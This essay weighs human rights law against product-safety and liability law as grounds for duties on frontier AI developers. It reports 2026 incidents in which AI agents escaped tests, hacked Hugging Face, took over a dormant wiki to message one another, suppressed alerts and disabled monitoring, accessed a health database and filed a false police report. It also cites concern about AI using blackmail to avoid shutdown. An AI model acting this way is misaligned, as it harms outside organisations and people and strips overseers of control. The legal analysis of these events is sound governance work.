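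Step 4 relies on some of the same sources. *General comment No. 36* mentions precaution only in its paragraph on the environment, which says states should pay it "due regard". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution against a state that had not properly assessed an industrial hazard, but the case concerned the right to private and family life, not the right to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life has to work in practice, which it cannot do if states may wait until a grave danger is certain.

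People from low-lying islands complained to a UN committee that Australia was not protecting them from rising seas. The committee considered the threat even though it was 10 to 15 years away, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could make the same argument about AI for as long as experts think the danger is some years away.

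The argument may not need the precautionary principle. If a catastrophe from AI is reasonably foreseeable, the UN committee's ordinary test already requires states to act. *Öneryıldız* also requires rules for dangerous activities, and that requirement does not depend on whether precaution is a general principle of law. The precautionary principle matters mainly for dangers that are still too uncertain to call foreseeable.

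### Uncertain odds and wide discretion

People disagree deeply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The American law professor John McGinnis replies that governments should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is not.

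The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized a more general objection to precaution. Almost every course of action carries some risk, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating. If a government stopped all AI research to prevent extinction, for example, patients might die without medicines that AI would have found, and they have a right to life too.

Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, accepting a large margin of safety if governments choose the cheapest way to achieve it. This suggests narrow rules for the most dangerous capabilities rather than a halt to AI in general. Such rules also avoid much of McGinnis's objection, since a rule against helping novices make pathogens would barely hinder medical research.

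Druzin and colleagues add that no aim of AI research could be proportionate to human extinction. That is true of extinction itself, but governments also need to know how small a chance of it they may accept, and human rights courts have never set a figure. Product-safety regulators face the same problem when they decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable, so neither framing has the advantage on this point.

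Even if the duty exists, states have wide latitude in choosing how to regulate. The European Court of Human Rights treats the duty to step in as "an obligation of means, not of result", so a state complies if it takes appropriate measures, whether or not they succeed. A court would probably find a violation if a state had no rules for an activity that its own experts called dangerous. It would be much less likely to do so if the state's rules let developers judge for themselves which risks are acceptable, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Druzin and colleagues leave the content of the rules for others to work out.

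They do mention a stricter possibility, under which developers would have to prove that a model is safe before a state allowed it on the market, but they acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, refused to interpret precaution as reversing the burden of proof in a case about a pulp mill on the border between Argentina and Uruguay.

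### People abroad and people not yet born

Someone could use a Californian AI model to design a pathogen that kills people in Lagos. *General comment No. 36* interprets the UN treaty as requiring states to regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life abroad. But the United States has long maintained that the treaty does not apply outside its borders.

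The European Court of Human Rights takes a narrower view of jurisdiction than the UN committee. In 2024 it rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. The judges refused to hold that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad merely because emissions from its territory affect them. The same reasoning would probably defeat a Portuguese complaint about an AI model that a company was training in France.

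This problem is less serious for the worst outcomes. A threat to all of humanity also threatens everyone in the country where the developer works, so that country's government owes its own residents a duty to reduce it. The problem is more serious for a regional catastrophe, such as an attack on another country's power grid.

Rights are also hard to apply to people who may never exist. The UN committee refers to the right to life of "present and future generations", again in the paragraph on the environment. A state can plausibly owe something to a child who will be born in 2040 and would die in a pandemic in 2050. But if humanity dies out in 2035, that child will never exist, and it is hard to say whose right anyone has violated.

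Many people who worry about extinction think the loss of all future generations is the worst thing about it. The rights-violation framing has no obvious way to count that loss, and neither does product liability, which requires an injured person. This may not matter in practice, because the lives of the eight billion people alive today are reason enough for a state to act.

### No court to order a halt

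Druzin and colleagues find human rights law attractive partly because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. That is true in Europe, but most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The United States has ratified the UN treaty but does not let individuals complain to the committee, and it declared on ratification that people could not rely on the treaty directly in American courts. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life also binds states as customary international law, which does not depend on ratification, but no international court can hear an individual's complaint against either country on that basis.

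Human rights courts are also slow. The final judgment in *Öneryıldız* came eleven years after the explosion. The European Court of Human Rights can issue an emergency order within days, but it usually does so to stop a deportation, and the order binds a government rather than a company.

A 2001 case suggests how a court might respond if a state asked it to stop a dangerous project before it caused harm. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to prevent Britain from starting up a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The judges ruled within a month, which shows that an international court can act quickly, but they did not find the situation urgent enough to stop the plant. Instead, they held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them.

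A new treaty could create a court or inspectorate with stronger powers. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) says discussion of how to enforce a moratorium on advanced AI is "only just emerging". It suggests studying the International Criminal Court, but acknowledges that the court's model would not transfer neatly.

### The UN rights chief calls for red lines

Until recently, UN human rights officials had mostly discussed AI in connection with privacy, discrimination and free expression. In *HRC63*, his opening statement to a session of the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (2026) said he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. He considers a system "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test or resorts to blackmail to stop its developers from switching it off.

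Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, connects the warning by Türk, the UN rights chief, with July's news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. Türk wanted the countries that host AI companies or are part of their supply chain to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and closer security cooperation within the industry, and said he would write to the companies himself.

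The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the Human Rights Council cannot bind states. It also notes that the AI Act bans particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, while Türk, the rights chief, was objecting to what some systems can do. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so when Türk spoke.

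Türk asked for "cast iron guarantees", which is more than the right to life requires. The European Court of Human Rights has said many times that nobody has a right to absolute safety. His speech is better evidence of how human rights officials now see the danger than of what the law obliges states to do. But it helps make the danger foreseeable, so after a catastrophe a government would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned it.

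### A company can lose only what it has

Product liability is supposed to prevent harm by making companies pay for the damage their products do. A company that must pay for all of that damage will spend money on safety whenever doing so costs less than the damage it prevents. This works for products like kettles, but it fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

Suppose a new AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected loss to society is $10 trillion divided by 1,000, or $10 billion. The developer's shareholders cannot lose more than the $100 billion the company is worth, so its expected liability is at most $100 billion divided by 1,000, or $100 million, which is 1 per cent of the expected loss.

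Now suppose that an extra year of testing would halve the risk and cost $1 billion.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected saving if testing halves the risk | $5 billion | $50 million |

The testing would benefit society by five times its cost, but the company would be spending $1 billion to save $50 million. If liability were its only reason for care, it would skip the tests. The gap between expected harm and expected liability also widens with the scale of the disaster. At $100 trillion in damage, the company's expected liability is still $100 million, only 0.1 per cent of the expected harm.

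Even these figures rest on assumptions that favor liability law, namely that survivors will sue, that courts will still be working and that someone can prove what caused the disaster. A developer's managers do have reasons besides liability to be careful, including protecting their own lives. But competition discourages caution, since a company that pauses for a year may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

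### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to repair liability law rather than abandon it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation for them. He proposes that courts award *punitive damages*, which go beyond the claimant's own loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

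Suppose the same weakness also gives the system in the example a one-in-five chance of a smaller accident that would do $10 million in damage. Ordinary liability leaves $9.9 billion of the expected catastrophic loss unpaid. If a court charges the company $49.5 billion whenever the smaller accident happens, the expected charge is one-fifth of that, or $9.9 billion. The company then bears the full $10 billion expected loss, which makes the year of testing well worth its cost.

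The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of the proposal with two further parts. One is strict liability, which means claimants need not prove carelessness. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that the law already applies strict liability to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities are dangerous even when done carefully. Claimants in such cases need not prove a defect either. Like *Öneryıldız*, this part of the proposal starts from a dangerous activity, so it goes somewhat beyond the product-defect framing.

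The other part is compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. It would make more money available than the developer owns. The developer would also pay for the risk in advance, through the premium, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. Insurance is the closest thing in the proposal to a duty that takes effect before any harm.

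The proposal depends on small accidents that give warning of large ones. If the smaller accident has only a 1-in-50 chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $495 billion, nearly five times what the company is worth and more than it could pay. If an AI system causes a catastrophe with no earlier accident, no court will have had a chance to make an award. A near miss that injures nobody, such as an escape that engineers stop in time, may also leave no one with a claim.

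Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the example, a company that eliminated those accidents this way would save $9.9 billion, and society would lose the warnings they provide. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and proposes making awards depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is right in principle, but a court would have to estimate how preventing one harm affects the risk of another that has never occurred.

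Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the claimant's loss would seldom be constitutional, and the award in the example is 4,950 times the loss. California, home to several frontier developers, does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages. Most European countries rarely award them, and the EU's new product liability directive provides only for compensation.

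Insurers would have little experience on which to base a premium, and no insurance market could cover $10 trillion. Since 1957 American law has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but has also capped their liability, and lawmakers might do the same for AI. If they set no cap and no insurer would sell the cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on the model.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives it a larger role because he thinks it deals directly with the core problem of frontier AI, the risk that developers impose on other people. A regulator has to know which precautions to order, while a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to find them itself. This is a good argument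 for accidents that a company could afford, but it holds for the largest ones only if courts, legislators and insurers all do things they have never done before.

### Why a recall comes too late

Product-safety regulation does not depend on what a company can afford to pay. The European Commission can have a general-purpose AI model withdrawn or recalled before it injures anyone, but whether this would work depends on how the developer distributes the model.

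Many frontier models run only on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers use them over the internet. These models are easier to withdraw than a physical product like a kettle, because the developer can switch off access for every customer at once. This would not stop anyone who had stolen a copy from using it.

Other developers publish their models' *weights*, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware, without an internet connection. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, often at little cost, and share the altered version.

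Car recalls work because the maker knows roughly who owns the cars, a car can't be copied, and most owners want their brakes repaired. Nobody has a list of the people who hold copies of a model's weights. Deleting one copy doesn't affect the rest, and people who want the model for an attack are the least likely to give it up. The developer also can't repair the copies remotely, as it could a chatbot on its own servers. Druzin and colleagues make the same point about containment, arguing that AI is code and that a person needs only enough computing power to run it.

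The largest models require expensive machines, which helps authorities by limiting how many people can run them. A recall order could also make the main download sites remove the files, which would stop casual users and slow down others. But the order would not reach copies that people already have, and more people will be able to run those copies as hardware gets cheaper.

A system that copied itself onto other people's computers would present the same problem, even if its developer had not chosen to publish it. Druzin and colleagues compare this possibility to a computer virus because there would be no central switch to turn off. An order to the developer would then go to a company that no longer controlled the product.

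The last effective moment to regulate an open model with catastrophic capabilities is therefore just before the developer publishes the weights. Under a licensing system like the one *Öneryıldız* describes, a public authority would decide whether to allow publication, whereas under the Code of Practice the developer decides alone.

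## How did each framing handle the AI agent escapes of 2026?

A model can also reach other people's computers before its developer decides whether to release it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that hundreds of agents carried out over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

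Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. OpenAI's agents spent two months occupying a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

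The direct victims were organisations, and nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki did measurable harm. Both framings are therefore harder to apply. Most product rules take effect once a product is on the market, and most human rights claims need a person whose rights are at stake.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody released?

OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. The Next Web points out that this matters because the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. The Act also excludes testing before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company is still using for research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some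 lawyers conclude the Act does not cover the tests.

Their reading fits the text well. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that the system complies. The agents did reach Hugging Face, but OpenAI meant to run a laboratory test. This leads to an odd result, because a company that openly tries out a hiring tool on real applicants needs a testing plan and normally their consent, while a company whose agents escape a sealed test has no extra duties. A court might read the exception for real-world testing more broadly to avoid that result, but it would have to stretch the definition.

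The exclusion covers only what happens before release, so it is less useful to a developer whose model was already on sale. Anthropic cannot rely on the exclusion if the Claude model was on the market when it attacked the three organisations. OpenAI also cannot rely on it for any released model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

The European Commission treats some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, and Pistillo argues that the Act applies once a company starts using a system for its own purposes. Neither view obviously covers a test that a company runs only to find out what a model can do. They fit better with the agents that OpenAI had deployed internally. The company reported in early October that those agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

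### A failure of risk assessment

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc reports. The Commission may therefore not have to show that the break-in itself violated the Act. Article 55 partly supports this view because it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's development. The recitals also expect providers to evaluate a model before they first release it. These duties would achieve little if a developer could not breach them before release.

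A developer could reply that the Act requires it to account for a model's development when it releases the model, but does not regulate the development as it happens. The Act treats the Rotterdam hiring tool similarly, since the company needs test records only if it launches the tool. On this reading, the duty never applies to a model that stays in the laboratory, however dangerous the tests were.

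The Commission would have a stronger case if it used the escapes as evidence about other models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell frontier models in the EU and have signed the Code of Practice, which requires developers always to assess the risks of cyber offence and loss of control. If a company relied on the same assessments for the models it sells, an escape suggests that its assessments of those models were inadequate too. The alleged breach would then concern a model on the market, so the research exclusion would not apply.

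OpenAI could answer that it guards its released models more strictly than those it experiments with. California's complaint supports that answer, since the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them when it experiments.

Timing is another reason for the Commission to concentrate on risk assessment. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after both the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could object to a fine for something it did before that date, but its objection would be weaker if its risk assessments were still inadequate in the autumn.

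### When must a developer report an incident that hurt nobody?

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these incidents by their results, such as a death or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, if Article 55 applies to the model at all. The wiki takeover is harder to classify, because OpenAI could argue that occupying someone else's abandoned site was not serious. The Next Web observes that the agents stole nothing and that misbehaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline.

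OpenAI reported the wiki incident anyway. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed receiving the report and said that such reports are "not just a tick-box", but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under. According to Reuters, the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they disclosed it publicly. A deadline of five or fifteen days would probably have passed by then, though OpenAI may have told the Commission before it told the public.

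The Code's deadlines also start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring can have a later deadline than one that watches its agents closely. Outsiders discovered both the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's best answer is that Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, so a developer that cannot detect them may be breaking a different part of the same duty.

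The reference to fundamental rights could cover some incidents that cause no physical or financial damage. For example, if the agents had copied the private email addresses of the wiki's former contributors, and this broke EU data protection law, the incident might have been reportable within fifteen days even if nobody lost money. There is no evidence that the agents did this.

### From an incident report to formal investigations

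After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin adds that the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen spoke to the Act's panel of independent scientists about the requests on 9 October. The first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

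In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the topics were security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The AI Office could ask this without first deciding whether the Act covers an unreleased model, because both companies also provide models that the Act plainly covers.

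The Commission asked for more information in November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

That month several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, from evaluating models itself to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check those declarations. The wiki takeover is good evidence for this, since neither OpenAI nor the AI Office found it.

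On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Stanciuc writes that the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings as of 6 December.

Under product-safety regulation, the AI Office has therefore asked questions but issued no order so far. It still acted faster than a human rights court would have, and it did not need a complaint from a victim to begin.

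### Two research exemptions

The Council of Europe's AI convention would treat these tests differently. Its research exemption for unreleased systems depends on whether the way the developer runs the test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, while the AI Act's exclusion depends mainly on whether the system has been placed on the market.

| Test | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
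| An unreleased model in a well-sealed environment | Excluded | Exempt |
| An unreleased model whose agents escape and reach a hospital's records | Probably still excluded, if the company meant to run a sealed test | Within scope, if the way the company ran the test made this possible |
| A model already on sale, in the same leaky environment | Within scope | Within scope |
| Whom the rules bind | The developer | The state, once it has joined and the treaty is in force |

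The Convention's condition fits the July incident better, because the danger came from the way OpenAI ran its test. California alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, used a flawed testing environment and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If so, the test had the potential to interfere with people's rights before the agents reached Hugging Face.

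Because the Convention sets no minimum for that potential, the condition is hard to apply to agents that can hack. No seal is perfect, so if a small potential is enough, hardly any testing of frontier agents is exempt. If governments require a large potential, they will probably depend on the developer's estimate, since the developer usually knows the most about the seal before the test.

The Convention contributed nothing to the response. It is not in force, and the United States, where both developers are based, has not ratified it. It might not help with a similar escape from a European laboratory either, because the EU plans to apply it to companies through the AI Act, and lawyers would again argue about the Act's own research exclusion.

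### Whose rights did the agents affect?

Companies can have human rights claims too. The ECHR protects their property. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tax authority had interfered with several companies' Article 8 rights by demanding a copy of everything on a server they shared, though it found the interference justified. A European company in Hugging Face's position could therefore count as a victim.

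But in July the intruder was a private company's software, so the victim would have to claim that the state had failed to protect it. The government would reply that hacking is already a crime, but EU rules on computer crime require intent and, as far as anyone knows, no person at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. A court might still find that civil law gives a company enough protection against a break-in.

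Individuals have a stronger claim when agents access personal information. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, lists several incidents that came to light after July. In one, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation. In another, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

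If the database had been European, patients in it could have cited *I v. Finland*, a 2008 judgment about a nurse with HIV who suspected that her colleagues at a public hospital had read her medical file. The hospital could not tell from its records who had opened it. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated her right to private life, even though she could not prove that anyone had read the file. Patients whose files an agent could access might therefore not have to prove that it opened them.

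That claim, however, would be against the state that ran the database and failed to secure it, and the developer would not be a party. A government might later try to recover its costs from the developer, but it would need another law to do so. Similarly, if a false tip in the Philadelphia case led the police to question an innocent person, the first question under human rights law would be what the police did with the tip.

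The dormant wiki gives human rights lawyers very little basis for a claim. Its owner may have a property claim, but the site had no active community whose discussions the agents disrupted, so a human rights court would have trouble identifying a victim. The AI Office has just as much trouble identifying a reporting deadline.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The BBC reported that this appeared to be the first such suit by a US state, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of testing "a dangerous product", but the suit's two grounds are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, not product liability or negligence.

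Product liability would have been a poor fit because OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone and the attack did not injure a consumer. The EU's new directive would not have helped either, because it gives companies no claim and a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service.

A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to enjoy, such as clean air or a passable road. In California it must affect a community or a considerable number of people, though it need not affect them all equally. A public official can ask a court to end it without identifying anyone who has suffered a particular loss. In effect, the law protects a right that belongs to the public, so a nuisance claim avoids the victim requirement that blocks many claims over diffuse harms at the European Court of Human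 Rights.

California Attorney General Bonta argues that anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet is at risk from OpenAI's experiments and should not have to pay for protection against them. OpenAI could reply that its agents broke into one company's servers, which belong to that company and not to the public. The state will point to the other incidents, since Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says most of the cases it has identified were low-severity and had little or no impact, so a court may have to examine them one by one.

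Courts disagree about using nuisance law against manufacturers. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer does not control its products after selling them. That objection is weak against OpenAI, which was running the agents itself. OpenAI is more like a factory whose fumes drift over a town, which is a traditional kind of nuisance. The California judgment helps explain why Bonta stresses that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its testing environment was flawed. Those allegations would also suit a negligence claim, but he has not brought one.

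The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring its internal policies. This claim concerns what the company told people, so it could succeed even if the court finds no nuisance.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone reports. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation it proves, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against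 Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer protection laws. The penalties were that large because the company had circulated deceptive marketing for surgical mesh so many times. Even so, an order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

OpenAI responds that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is a weak defence, since a factory owner cannot excuse fumes by pointing to other factories. Bot Mutiny reports no known ruling as of 17 November.

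Other American claims also avoid the question of whether the model was on the market. The nonprofits' suit against the five companies relies on the Unfair Competition Law too and asks only for an injunction. In an earlier suit, filed on 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit also cites a state law, in effect since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

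The January law removes one defense, but the nonprofit still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access to a computer without permission or causes such access. OpenAI says it did not find out about the attack until Hugging Face told it.

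## What could duties on frontier developers rest on?

The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI treats testing unreleased models as dangerous in itself, whatever the company later sells. Unlike product law, which starts with the product that failed, human rights law starts with the person harmed.

Advocates of binding duties on frontier developers have argued from each of these starting points. The choice affects what a law can sensibly require. A rule about products, for example, gives an authority little reason to inspect a model that only the developer's own staff use.

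### Companies and human rights

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed 31 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which spell out the company's responsibility to respect rights. A company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harm, and should try to prevent harm that its business partners do in connection with its products. The method is *human-rights due diligence*, a continuing process with four steps:

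1. The company works out whom its activities might harm, and consults those people.
2. It gives someone the authority and the budget to act on the findings.
3. It checks whether the action worked.
4. It tells the people affected, and others outside the company, what it has done.

Under the official commentary, companies should start due diligence as early as possible in a new activity, which for a frontier developer means before a training run begins. Due diligence also covers a model that never leaves the company, because the responsibility depends on who might get hurt, not on whether anything is for sale. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023) argued that governments and companies had largely neglected the human rights framework in their AI initiatives, although it already offered standards they could build on.

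The best objection to relying on rights is that they don't specify what technical safety requires. The Guiding Principles tell a developer to find out whether its model endangers lives, but not how to test the model for skill in biology, how long to test it or which result should stop the project. Consulting the people at risk is also awkward because a pandemic could affect anyone, whereas a mining company can meet the villagers downstream of its mine.

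The EU made due diligence a legal duty, then cut it back. Its 2024 directive on corporate sustainability due diligence applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In February 2026 an amending directive raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Non-EU companies must comply if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The amendment also capped fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and removed an EU-wide rule on compensation for victims, who will have to rely on national law. Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

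Google and Microsoft easily exceed these thresholds, but Mistral AI, the best-known European developer, is far too small. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic exceed them depends on their European revenue. The directive covers a company's own operations, so it might apply if an agent escaped during a test and endangered hospital patients. It covers much less of what happens after a sale, mainly the businesses that distribute, transport or store the company's products, so it probably wouldn't cover a customer who used a model to attack a hospital.

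### The GDPR as a model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is a better example of rights that bind companies. It gives effect to the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Individuals can also sue the company, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that even minor distress can qualify for compensation if the claimant proves it.

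The GDPR also applies before a model is on the market. Training on personal data counts as processing it, so a developer must assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a regulator might order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

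This partly answers the complaint about technical detail. The GDPR requires only "appropriate" security, but regulators have decided case by case what that means. When Britain's regulator fined British Airways £20 million in 2020 over a theft of customers' data, it listed precautions the airline should have taken, such as limiting access to its systems and requiring a second proof of identity at login. But security engineers already agreed on those precautions, and they have no comparable agreement on how to contain a capable AI agent. The fine also came two years after the theft.

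The GDPR protects people only in how their personal data is used. A model trained on scientific papers could help someone make a pathogen without misusing anybody's personal data. To cover that danger, legislators would have to write a similar law for the right to life, with its own regulator and technical rules.

### What product safety offers, and when it starts

Supporters of product safety can argue that their approach is more precise. A tester doesn't have to decide whose rights are at stake before measuring how much a model helps novices through a laboratory procedure. One named company is responsible for passing the test, and an authority can take the model off the market if the model fails. The Guiding Principles include no equivalent power to withdraw a model.

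The main weakness is timing. The escapes of July 2026 happened during tests, and the AI Act largely excludes testing before release. A developer might also keep its most capable model for internal research indefinitely. Product law would then have no customers to protect, but the model could still harm outsiders.

Drug regulation shows that product rules can apply before anything is sold. An American company that wants to try a new drug on volunteers must first send its evidence and its plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which has 30 days to object and can stop the trial at any time. A law on AI could similarly require a developer to submit its containment plan before testing agents that can hack. But the drug rules take effect when someone is about to take the drug, which is an easy moment to identify. An AI model can reach outsiders from a test that its developer believed was sealed,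 so the law would have to cover sealed tests too. Such a law would mainly regulate how the company runs its laboratory, rather than its product.

### Does EU law protect rights or stability?

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (also circulated as *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*), Mei and Sag (2025) reject the common view that fundamental rights drive EU law on AI. They associate that view above all with the law professor Anu Bradford, whose 2023 book *Digital Empires* contrasts a rights-driven EU with a market-driven United States and a state-driven China.

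Mei and Sag argue that the EU uses the language of rights to justify tools for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They trace this to Europe's long effort to prevent conflict among its states and tie their economies together. They compare European and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation, and find that the European ones are not meaningfully based on rights. They argue that other democracies should judge EU rules on evidence and argument, rather than copy them on the assumption that anyone who cares about rights must do so. They don't claim that the American approach is better.

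Bradford's side can reply that a law may protect rights whatever its purpose. A person who wins compensation under the GDPR has enforced a right, even if legislators passed the regulation to keep the single market running. The EU's Court of Justice also put rights ahead of stability in 2014, when it struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for police use. The court found that the directive interfered too much with privacy and data protection.

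The reply works well for the GDPR. It is weaker for the AI Act, which gives individuals no right of redress and whose duties on frontier developers concern the control of risk. But this need not be a problem for supporters of product safety. If those duties exist to control risk, critics can judge them by whether they control it, and the failure to cover dangerous tests counts against them.

### Regulating the activity

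Chemical plant regulation is a precedent for rules that do not depend on a sale. In 1976 an accident at a plant near the Italian town of Seveso spread dioxin over the surrounding area. The EU's Seveso directive now applies to any site that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. For chlorine, the lighter duties begin at 10 tonnes and the full duties at 25. An operator above the higher threshold must send the authorities a safety report before the site starts up, prepare an emergency plan and normally accept an inspection every year. If the operator's precautions are seriously deficient, the authorities must forbid the site to operate.

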